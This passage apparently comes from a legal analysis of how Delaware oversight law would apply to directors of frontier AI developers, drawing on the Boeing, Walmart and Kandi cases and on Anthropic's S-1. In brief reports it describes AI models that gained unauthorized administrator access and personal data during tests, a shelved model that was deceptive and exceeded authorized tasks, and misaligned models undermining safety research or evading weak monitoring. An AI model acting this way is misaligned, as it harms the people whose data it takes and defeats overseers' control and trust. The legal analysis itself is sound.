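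The AmerisourceBergen claim eventually failed for reasons unrelated to the size of the plant. The company's board appointed a special litigation committee of independent directors to decide whether the suit should continue. After 77 interviews, the committee's sole remaining member concluded that the directors had not consciously ignored warnings. The board had understood the plant to be a state-regulated pharmacy outside the FDA's rules, and one director who shared that view had formerly run the FDA. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in November 2023. Directors of a company with an AI unit could make a similar defense if they honestly believed a new AI statute did not cover a particular model.

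### Walmart's pharmacies

Walmart's pharmacy business was much larger, though still a modest part of the company. According to Laster (2023) in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters’ Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, Walmart had more than 5,000 pharmacies, and its health division had brought in at least 8 percent of annual revenue since 2011. Opioids accounted for only some of those sales. Walmart had agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle opioid claims nationwide, and its stockholders sought to hold the directors and officers liable for the company's losses.

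Laster considered three sets of allegations. The first concerned a 2011 settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration that gave Walmart four years to set up a proper compliance system in its pharmacies. A January 2012 memo to two board committees described significant remaining problems and implied that Walmart would not comply until 2017. The compliance team had estimated that it needed $40 million but received $11 million. Laster had to accept reasonable inferences from the allegations at that stage, and he inferred that directors knew Walmart was breaking its commitments and let it continue. He also let the second set of claims proceed, about the pharmacies' later violations of federal drug law.

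He dismissed the third set, which concerned Walmart's wholesale distribution of opioids to its own pharmacies. The complaint supported an inference that Walmart had broken the law there too, but the stockholders had not shown that directors knew about it, and management had closed the wholesale business after lawsuits drew attention to it. All three sets of claims involved the same company and the same drugs, and the outcomes differed because of what the directors knew. The health division's 8 percent share of revenue did not decide any of them.

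Size can still matter as evidence of what directors knew or intended. Walmart's lawyers relied on an earlier case in which the delivery company UPS had carried about 78,000 illegal cigarette shipments over roughly four years, while delivering more than 18 million packages a day. The judge would not infer from such a small proportion that UPS's directors had approved lawbreaking for profit. Laster saw Walmart's case as different because the complaint described a plan to use prescriptions to bring shoppers into its stores to buy other things, which made the pharmacies important beyond their own sales. Management had also pressed pharmacists to work faster.

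A developer may give its models away or bundle them with other products, so a model's own revenue can be a poor measure of its value to the company. Meta, for example, might use a free assistant to keep people on its social networks. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if managers had also cut legally required safety tests to speed up the assistant's release, and the directors knew. An illegal experiment by a small research team, unknown to the board, would look more like the UPS case.

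Laster also wrote that a board might reasonably decide at first not to build a monitoring system for a minor risk, but that this decision becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates that the risk has grown into a core compliance concern. Once the risk reaches a "tipping point", the absence of a system can support a claim. This reasoning fits AI well, since a board that sensibly left its research lab alone ten years ago may have no excuse for doing so now.

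The Walmart case settled without a judgment on whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Laster approved the $123 million settlement in December 2024, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), a law firm for one of the plaintiffs.

### When the same AI is behind every product

Contrary to the diversification argument, Stanford Law School's article on self-improving AI concludes that a company with many products that depend on the same AI is more exposed to its failure than a company with one product. The article considers a system that, with limited human approval, makes lasting changes to how it improves itself and gets better at making such changes. It treats this kind of AI as a process for building and maintaining products. If ten product lines depend on the same process, a failure can spread through all of them at once, so the article concludes that the company cannot dismiss the failure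 as a local loss.

The argument is right that separate products may share a hidden weakness, and ten businesses offer little protection if they all fail for the same reason. But it does not quite show that the diversified company is *more* exposed. A single-product company could also lose all its revenue, and it has no other business to rely on. The diversified company could lose more dollars, but not a larger share of its revenue. It may also be able to restore an earlier version of the software in some of its products, if it has kept one it trusts.

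The argument also covers some catastrophes better than others. Search, email and cloud services might all become unreliable if a self-modifying system had been corrupting code throughout Google. If a terrorist used Gemini to help make a weapon, those services would keep working. Customers might leave in disgust, but the shared technology would not itself have caused the other businesses to fail.

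The article acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as mission-critical. It leaves open the factual question of which existing systems meet its definition. Ordinary use of one model in many products would not be enough to meet it, because the model may not be changing the way it improves.

### Important to the company, but is it a legal risk?

Even if a court accepted that AI was vital to Alphabet's or Meta's future, the directors would have a good argument that a technology can be central to a company's strategy without all its dangers being matters of legal compliance. SolarWinds's stockholders lost on this point. Spending $91 billion in a year makes AI a very large business risk, but it does not show that the company broke a law.

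An article from Stanford Law School partly anticipates this. It advises companies' lawyers to present self-improving AI to directors as a matter of safety and compliance, because a record that treats it as an efficiency project would look more like SolarWinds. That is sensible, but a lawyer's label cannot create a legal duty. The article adds that California's SB 53 requires covered developers to assess catastrophic risk however many products they sell. This duty applies to a developer inside a conglomerate as well as to a start-up, but that does not make compliance central to the conglomerate's business. Walmart, for example, must obey thousands of rules, few of which could threaten its future.

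The plaintiff would have to show that the violation itself was of a kind that could seriously damage the company, not just that AI is central to Alphabet and that Alphabet broke an AI law. Unlike filing a summary late, skipping promised tests for biological misuse might qualify, because it could cause a disaster that drives away customers and leads regulators to restrict the company's models. The burden is lighter in a red-flags case, where the risk need not be central to the company.

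The same distinction affects how a court would read the charters that set each board committee's duties. Microsoft has assigned responsible AI to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. In 2024, Alphabet's stockholders rejected a proposal to add AI to the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter, and Amazon's rejected a proposal to create a separate board committee for AI.

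A general risk committee was enough to protect Citigroup's directors in a case about business risk. Bubb and Cohen note that such a committee did not suffice at Boeing in 2021 because its mandate focused on financial risk and left out aircraft safety. If catastrophic AI risk is only a business risk, a charter that never mentions AI may be adequate. If it is a central compliance risk, even a charter that assigns "responsible AI" to a committee may fall short when the committee hears about bias and privacy but never about the legally required tests for catastrophic harm.

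## Is a board liable for a risk it knew about and accepted?

The directors of a frontier developer can hardly claim that they have never heard of catastrophic AI risk, so a lawsuit would probably depend on what they did about it. Three hypothetical boards handle the risk differently. The first never asks whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The second commissions studies, debates the estimates and approves a lawful release. The third approves a release after learning that it would break a safety statute. In each case, the model then contributes to several hundred deaths and the company loses billions of dollars.

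### How the business judgment rule treats each board

A board that studied the risk and lawfully went ahead gets the full protection of the business judgment rule, even if its decision was unwise. To overcome the rule's presumption in the directors' favor, a plaintiff would have to show, for example, that they had a conflict of interest, were grossly negligent in informing themselves or acted in bad faith.

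A board that never asked about the risk made no decision for the business judgment rule to protect. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) that the rule does not apply when directors abdicate their duties or fail to act without consciously choosing to. But the plaintiff still has to prove bad faith and, after the Citigroup and SolarWinds rulings, probably a legal violation too. If the risk was lawful, ignoring it may therefore expose a board to little more liability than studying and accepting it.

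The rule never protects a board that knowingly broke the law, even if the directors expected the violation to be profitable, as a Delaware judge wrote in 2011 about the coal company Massey Energy. A thorough memo concluding that the release is illegal makes their position worse, because it proves they knew. An honest mistake about what the law required would still be a defense, as in the AmerisourceBergen case.

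Boeing's directors resembled the board that studied the risk. According to Zurn's August 2026 opinion, they discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and their safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In October 2023 they authorized a $100 million investment in a struggling supplier whose defective parts had worried them. Zurn dismissed the claim, writing that Delaware does not hold directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized." But Boeing's board was hearing about loose parts and repairs, along with management's plans to deal with them, while a frontier developer's board might hear that there is some chance of a catastrophe and that nobody knows how to rule it out.

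### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for its first public sale of stock on October 26, 2026. Companies use the filing, called a Form S-1, to describe their business and its risks to investors. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's filing has 38 pages on risks.

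ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main passage. In it, Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic named misuse, weaponization, replication and a high degree of autonomy as particular dangers. It also conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and had not always held. It wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

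Anthropic's filing describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, as both a danger and a plan. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. If those models were misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend, they could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Ortutay quotes a related warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

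Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

When Anthropic amended the filing on November 2, it added that it might soon reach a threshold in its safety policy for AI that significantly speeds up progress, though it had not concluded that any current model had crossed it. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the company also said it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision, even if that became technically possible.

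Anthropic was fairly direct about competition. According to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), it acknowledged that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In a draft that Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) describes, Anthropic also admitted that developing highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm".

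### Knowledge or an informed choice?

A plaintiff suing Anthropic's directors could start with the company's registration statement. Federal law requires a majority of directors to sign it, so those who signed could not easily claim ignorance of what it says about catastrophe. One director, the chief executive Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, Nolan reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, puts the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considers the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei's estimate would be more useful to the plaintiff because he sits on the board, while Hubinger's is only evidence of what an employee believed.

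*Stone*, however, requires that directors know they are neglecting a duty, not just that a danger exists. Directors of airlines and drug companies know that their products might kill people, but they may still honestly believe that the company is handling the danger properly.

The directors could also use the filing's wording in their defense. The main passage reports that people have raised concerns, without stating that the board shares them. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly, in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from later claims that it misled investors, so a warning does not prove that the board discussed the subject.

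The plaintiff could make a stronger argument by combining passages. Anthropic described catastrophe as a danger of AI without appropriate safeguards, and then admitted that its own safeguards were incomplete. Specific incidents would be even better evidence. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then reached an individual's personal information. But Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the directors could reasonably have seen the incidents as faults to correct.

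The directors could use the same filing to argue that they made an informed choice. The founders told investors that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On that account, building frontier models is part of the company's strategy for making AI safer. Courts do not usually second-guess a company's strategy, even one that may be wrong.

An S-1's warning to investors is poor evidence of how a board reached a decision. The board's minutes would be more useful, since they might show whether directors saw estimates of the risk, asked what a delay would cost or considered a safer plan. If the minutes show that they did, the S-1 supports their defense. If they don't, the S-1 could become the plaintiff's best document, because the directors would have signed a warning about the end of humanity with no record of having discussed it.

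Disclosing a risk does not excuse directors from their duties either, because people who buy stock after reading a warning have not voted to excuse them.

### Would a better-informed board have stopped?

Even if a plaintiff proved that a board had ignored a lawful risk in bad faith, causation would be difficult to prove. Arlen sees this difficulty as the reason Delaware has confined oversight liability to legal violations. In Arlen's account, the plaintiff must show that a board doing its job would have discovered the problem and stopped it. If the problem was illegal, the plaintiff can easily prove that the board would have stopped it, because directors who discover a violation must end it. But if it was a business risk, the directors could have let the company continue as long as they rationally expected it to profit, so better oversight might not have changed anything.

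Anthropic's S-1 would help its directors here. If they signed more than 90 pages of warnings and kept developing frontier models, a plaintiff would struggle to show that another presentation on the risks would have led them to stop.

Arlen's argument is less convincing when a board had more choices than continuing or stopping. Suppose a release carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing the company $100 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million. A month of extra testing would have cost $20 million and removed the danger. An informed board would not have abandoned the model, but it would probably have paid for the testing. In that case poor oversight caused the loss, even though taking the risk was lawful.

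Showing that the company broke the law may also do less to establish causation than Arlen suggests, at least under a statute like California's SB 53. Directors who discover that managers skipped tests promised in the company's safety framework must have the tests done, but they do not have to cancel the release unless the framework requires it. The tests might also have found nothing. The plaintiff would therefore still have to show that obeying the law would have prevented the disaster.

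Arlen's reasoning also has an exception. Directors may continue with a business risk if they *rationally* expect a profit. If no rational board would have continued, the plaintiff could prove causation without showing a legal violation.

### A small chance of destroying everything

Delaware courts do not appear to have decided whether directors can act in good faith when they accept a small chance of destroying the company, its stockholders and everyone else. The closest doctrines concern waste and irrationality.

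Directors commit waste when they approve an exchange so one-sided that no business person of sound judgment could think the company had received enough in return. The Delaware Supreme Court described waste this way in *Brehm v. Eisner*, its 2000 ruling on Disney's severance payment to its former president. The doctrine fits giveaways better than risky business decisions. In the Citigroup case, Chancellor Chandler dismissed the claims over the bank's subprime losses but let the stockholders pursue a waste claim over the departing chief executive's retirement package. A developer that releases a dangerous model receives revenue and perhaps a lead over its rivals, so a waste claim would probably fail.

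Irrationality is a more promising argument, but the cases on it are not entirely consistent. In *Brehm*, the Supreme Court called irrationality "the outer limit of the business judgment rule". Four years earlier, in *Caremark*, Allen had written that directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge later considers "irrational", if they used a rational process or were trying in good faith to advance the company's interests. One way to reconcile the two, which the opinion in *Brehm* suggests, is to treat an irrational decision as evidence that the directors were not acting in good faith.

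A gamble that risks global catastrophe can look rational if a board counts only the company's money. Suppose success would raise the company's value by 10 percent and failure would destroy the company along with everything else. The gamble breaks even when the chance of failure is *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the gain from success as a fraction of the company's value. Here that is about 9 percent. The figure is so high because the calculation limits the loss to the company's entire value and leaves out everyone else's losses.

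For an investor with 5 percent of her savings in the company, the same gamble would increase her savings by half a percent if it succeeded and wipe them out if it failed. She should refuse it if the chance of failure is above about 0.5 percent, even without counting the risk to her own life.

Delaware directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, not as owners of diversified portfolios. Vice Chancellor Laster applied this rule in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in 2024, when he dismissed a Meta stockholder's claim that the company's directors should have considered how its pursuit of profit harmed diversified investors' other holdings. A board that accepted a 2 percent chance of global catastrophe for a 10 percent gain could therefore argue that it was pursuing the company's interests, even though the choice would be terrible for most of its stockholders.

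Directors can also argue that if rivals will build equally dangerous models anyway, a company that holds back gives up its profits without removing the danger. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could hurt its business. Anthropic would therefore face some of the risk even if it stopped building such models. But every leading developer can make this argument about the others, and a company that pushes ahead may cause its rivals to hurry. The relevant question is how much risk the company's own decision adds. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent does not measure this, because it covers AI as a whole.

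Anthropic's directors must weigh such a risk differently because the company is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must therefore take into account the deaths of people outside the company.

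A stockholder would still find that duty hard to enforce. Delaware's statute treats directors as having met it if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to strike a proper balance does not count as bad faith for exculpation if the director had no conflict of interest. The public benefit form protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it gives stockholders little extra help against directors who take too much risk.

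The directors' motives could matter more than the odds of catastrophe. Suppose a director wrote in an email that the release would probably do the company more harm than good, but that he wanted to be among the people who built the first superintelligence. He would be acting for a purpose other than the company's interest, which is one of the examples of bad faith in *Stone*. Without that kind of evidence, a court would probably defer to informed directors who lawfully accepted a small chance of catastrophe. The existing cases give little guidance on how large that chance would have to be before a court stopped deferring.

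### When accepting the risk could itself be a crime

A risk might also be unlawful even if no AI statute forbids it. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly endanger other people's lives, and reckless killing can be manslaughter. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors can charge companies as well as individuals. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started.

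If a release met the definition of recklessness, directors who had carefully studied the danger and gone ahead could be accused of approving a crime. Anthropic's S-1 would help a plaintiff show that its directors knew of the danger, but the plaintiff would also have to show that they knew the release was illegal.

The directors could reasonably argue that the risk was neither substantial nor unjustifiable. They could cite the medical and scientific benefits they expected, and that regulators had allowed the release. "Substantial" is hard to apply when the possible harm is so large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but a judge used to cases about drunk drivers and faulty power lines might consider one in a million too remote to count. Defense lawyers could also adapt Bubb and Cohen's objection to vague legal duties, since almost any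 grave danger might count as a possible crime.

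## Do safety frameworks and board safety committees protect directors?

Stockholders have sued Boeing's directors over aircraft safety twice in Delaware. The first suit, over the 737 MAX crashes, was against a board that had no committee responsible for safety, and it settled for $237.5 million. By the time of the second, over the door-plug blowout, the board had added such a committee, and the suit failed in August 2026. Morgan Zurn decided both cases, so a change of judge does not explain the different outcomes. Frontier developers now have safety frameworks and, in some cases, board safety committees. The Boeing cases are the best guide to how much these would help directors in court.

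### Boeing before and after its safety committee

According to the complaint in the 737 MAX case, Boeing's board had no regular time to discuss aircraft safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers raised the subject when they chose to, and warnings they had seen never reached the directors. After the first crash, in 2018, the board allegedly treated the crash as a public-relations and litigation problem. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Zurn allowed both forms of oversight claim to proceed, one over the missing reporting system and the other over the ignored red flags.

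The parties settled two months later, and the directors' insurers paid. Zurn recounts that the settlement also required governance reforms, including an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, an internal safety organization that reported to the committee, and at least three directors with relevant expertise. Boeing also had to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Workers had removed the plug's four bolts during a repair and never put them back, and nobody had inspected the work or recorded the removal. A federal audit then identified 97 alleged failures to comply with regulations. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement that had let it avoid prosecution over the crashes.

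According to the board's records, however, its safety committee met about nine times a year. It reviewed a register of safety risks, reports on in-flight incidents, and updates on a confidential channel for employees to raise concerns. Managers were supposed to tell directors about a serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more the following week, and arranged for some members to join a factory inspection.

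The pension funds behind the door-plug suit tried to use these records against the directors. Their complaint recited three years of reports and presentations over 95 pages, and they argued that nearly every update on manufacturing risk was a red flag. Zurn objected that treating the updates this way would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She also agreed with Boeing's lawyers that the term "red flag" becomes meaningless if it applies to everything.

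The reports helped the directors because they usually described what managers were doing about each problem. The hardest example for them was "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Improper stamping was a compliance problem, not just a business one. It stayed at about the same level from 2021 through 2023, and according to the board's own papers, efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers had studied the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified the instructions. A board that receives bad news together with a serious plan can apparently give the plan a couple of years to work.

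The directors also benefited from a lack of evidence that they knew about specific failings. Compliance reports in 2022 and 2023 mentioned formal notices from the Federal Aviation Administration, the aircraft regulator, but the pension funds could not show that the board knew what the notices were about. Zurn would not infer that the notices concerned missing records of removed parts, one of the failings behind the blowout.

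The pension funds also alleged that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. Zurn found no evidence that the targets broke any law, and noted that Boeing had postponed increases when defects or regulators required it. The equivalent for a frontier developer is its release schedule, and a record of delayed launches should help its directors in the same way.

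The two cases are hard to compare directly because the crashes killed hundreds of people, while the blowout killed nobody. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, lists the minor injuries and the board's long effort to overhaul safety among the facts that distinguish the door-plug case from claims that survived. They also think Zurn took a narrower view of oversight liability than other recent rulings did. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) treats the ruling as a restatement of old law, issued while other states were telling companies that Delaware had become unfriendly to directors.

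In August, AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported that it was unclear whether the pension funds could appeal. No public sign of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026, well after the 30 days Delaware normally allows.

### How news reaches a developer's directors

A safety framework sets out which tests staff should run and which safeguards they should apply, but by itself it does not do what Boeing's committee did. A court would also ask how the results reach the board.

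On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks much like Boeing's. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would become an independent oversight body of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Company leaders were to brief it on safety evaluations before major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

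But under those commitments the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds the models and has outside investors. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. An oversight claim on the company's behalf would target the company's directors, who would have to show that they were informed too. Most of them also sat on the foundation's board when the arrangement began, which would help them show this. If the committee learned of a danger and the company's board did not, the company's directors could end up in the same position as Blue Bell's, with competent safety staff but no regular way of hearing from them.

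OpenAI also agreed that on questions of safety and security, its directors would consider only the company's mission, not its investors' financial interests. This agreement gives the directors more freedom to stop a release. It would also help a plaintiff who found minutes showing that they had decided a safety question based on sales targets, because they would have disregarded a duty they knew about. The plaintiff might still have to argue that breaking a promise to an attorney general counts as breaking the law. The case over Walmart's failure to keep its settlement with the Drug Enforcement Administration is a useful precedent, although that settlement was based on federal drug law.

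Other developers' frameworks have left more of the decision to management. Under Google's 2025 framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead. Sharing this with the board matters a great deal in court because it gives directors a regular source of information.

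Officers can be liable as well. According to Stanford Law School, Delaware has recognized since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's that officers have a duty to oversee their own areas, which includes reporting red flags to the board. A safety officer who knowingly kept an alarming test result from the directors could therefore face a claim that the directors would escape.

### Committees on paper and promises in public

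*Hughes v. Hu*, a 2020 opinion by Vice Chancellor Laster, shows how Delaware courts treat a committee that barely functions. Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts based in China, admitted in March 2014 that its financial controls had a serious weakness and promised to fix it. Its audit committee met for 45 minutes that May. It next met in March 2015, for 50 minutes, and then in March 2016, for 30 minutes. Two weeks after the 2016 meeting, the committee approved over $42 million of related-company transactions that it had previously missed. Kandi later had to restate nearly three years of accounts.

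The defendants replied that Kandi had an audit committee, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an outside auditor. Laster called these the "trappings of oversight" and let the claim proceed. He contrasted Kandi with General Motors, which recalled 28 million vehicles over faulty ignition switches. A court had dismissed the claim against GM's directors because they regularly reviewed the company's main risks and heard presentations on product safety, so the stockholders could argue only that the reporting system should have been better. Directors who actively oversee risk through a mediocre system are therefore safer from liability than directors who set up committees but do little oversight.

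*Three Is Not A Trend* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) objected that Kandi's audit committee was nothing like most others. The leading AI developers' committees are probably nothing like Kandi's either. But these companies release models so often that even a conscientious committee could fall behind. A committee that met once a year would learn about several models only after customers had been using them for months.

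Kandi's committee claimed to have reviewed or approved policies on related-party dealings, but the company could not produce them when the stockholder asked. *Citing Thin Board Record* (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, 2020) explains that Laster took the absence of documents as evidence against the directors. His reasoning applies more widely, so a developer that announces a board review of each model should expect stockholders to ask for the documents.

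Safety frameworks create a different risk for directors, because they contain promises that the company can break. Where California's SB 53 makes those promises binding, managers who tell the board that the company skipped a promised test are reporting a violation of the law. Directors who then do nothing are much more exposed to liability than Boeing's directors were.

A framework with definite thresholds also makes warnings harder to dismiss. Zurn described the reports to Boeing's board as at most "yellow flags". Much of what an AI developer's board hears is similarly general, such as a prediction that models may soon help novices make weapons. But a framework may require a particular safeguard once a model passes a particular test. If the board then learns from a memo that the model has passed the test and lacks the safeguard, that warning would be hard to describe as only a yellow flag.

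The board could respond by changing the framework. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, though the change would not excuse an earlier violation. Revisions are common. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as better evidence about what a test measures. If the minutes showed that a board loosened a threshold just before a launch with no new evidence, the change might still be lawful, but the plaintiff would have a much stronger argument that the directors' motives were improper.

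False statements about oversight can also be evidence of bad faith. After the 737 MAX crashes, David Calhoun, then Boeing's lead director, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. At the pleading stage, Zurn treated these statements as false and as a sign that directors knew what they should have been doing. An AI developer's directors would face the same inference if they said publicly that the board reviewed every major release when the minutes showed it had not.

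Investors misled about safety can also sue on their own behalf under federal securities law. A federal judge let such a suit against Boeing proceed, but an appeals court took away its class-action status, according to *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (Reuters, 2026). *Investors Ask 4th Circuit To Reconsider Boeing Class Certification Decision* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the investors asked for a rehearing in September. The pension funds had separately brought securities claims in federal court on Boeing's behalf over the directors' role in alleged misstatements about safety oversight, and a judge refused to dismiss those claims. Zurn declined to treat that refusal as evidence of bad faith in her case, because misdescribing oversight is a different wrong from failing at it.

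Even a genuine committee and accurate public statements will not protect directors who put off dealing with a specific violation. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), stockholders of Regions Bank alleged that its directors had learned of illegal practices but took a year and a half to end them. Yim and colleagues explain that Chancellor McCormick inferred bad faith because the board had apparently used the time to plan how to replace the revenue it would lose by ending them. She also accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone.

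If a board learns that a model already on sale lacks a legally required safeguard, the Regions ruling is a better guide than the Boeing ruling. Engineers might need months to build the safeguard. If the company withdraws or restricts the model in the meantime, the directors have a strong defense. If they keep selling it to avoid losing customers, they have done roughly what the Regions directors allegedly did. For self-improving AI, Stanford Law School suggests that bad faith would be easiest to plead if directors went ahead with a design decision without adequate controls after someone had specifically told them it would make the system impossible to monitor.

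### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an organization that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed Anthropic's safety work several times in 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

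For now, the October review would probably help Anthropic's directors. The company gave outside reviewers its internal report and let them publish their criticism without redactions, although it had the right to veto publication. The reviewers also agreed that the risk was low. It would be hard to accuse a board of bad faith for relying on that conclusion.

The same review would help a plaintiff if a Claude model later caused serious damage that the monitoring missed. The directors would have had months to respond to a written warning about that weakness. They would need to show that the review reached them and that they had asked management what it planned to do. They could still argue that SB 53 does not require an assessment to convince METR, so a weak argument for safety is not necessarily a violation.

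The October review also followed an earlier warning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

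The November criticism is potentially the most useful to a plaintiff, because it concerns a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. If crossing that threshold required the company to act and it did not, it might have broken its framework. But "plausible" is well short of certain, and Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on management and other experts. Anthropic's directors could believe their own scientists over METR's, provided they knew about the disagreement and took it seriously. A judge who followed McCormick might consider all the reviews together, which would make any silence from the board harder to defend.

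Anthropic's August report also disclosed some lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted, and another in which a production training run trained a model directly on misaligned behavior. He notes that Anthropic did not have to disclose them. A defense lawyer would cite the disclosures as proof that the company looks for its mistakes and admits them. But they also prove that the company knew about the lapses, so a second, more damaging lapse with unmonitored agents would be much harder to excuse.

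### A shelved model and a White House deadline

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to assess. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

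This would help OpenAI's directors for the same reason that postponed production increases helped Boeing's. The company had a test, the model failed it, and the company gave up a launch. The decision would help the directors most if minutes showed that the Safety and Security Committee had seen the results and that the board had heard about them. If managers acted alone and the directors learned of the decision from the news, it would be evidence of good management but little evidence of board oversight.

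The decision also gives plaintiffs a point of comparison for later releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model or a successor caused a disaster through deception, a plaintiff would ask for its test results and compare them with those of the model OpenAI had considered unfit. Directors who had approved the release despite seeing worse results would need a good explanation. Shelving a release may not end the risk either, because staff may keep using the model internally, which SB 53 also covers.

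More companies will soon have similar evidence to offer. On December 3, 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are part of implementing a White House accord on AI that companies signed with President Trump in September.

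Because the accord is voluntary, missing a deadline would not break the law. A stockholder who relied on the accord alone would have the same problem as SolarWinds's stockholders, who cited guidance that did not bind the company. The accord therefore favors boards at first, since they will be able to point to a safety team and an auditor. But laws against deception could apply if a company falsely claimed in public that it had met the deadlines.

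The balance may change once the auditors begin to report. If an auditor told directors that the company was breaking SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, the directors would have to act. The effect will depend largely on whether auditors report to directors or only to management, and on how independent the auditors are. One warning sign at Kandi was that its auditor had no other clients, and the audit committee later left management to choose a replacement. An auditor that depended on one AI developer for most of its income would protect that developer's directors much less.

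### Do courts reward safety or good minutes?

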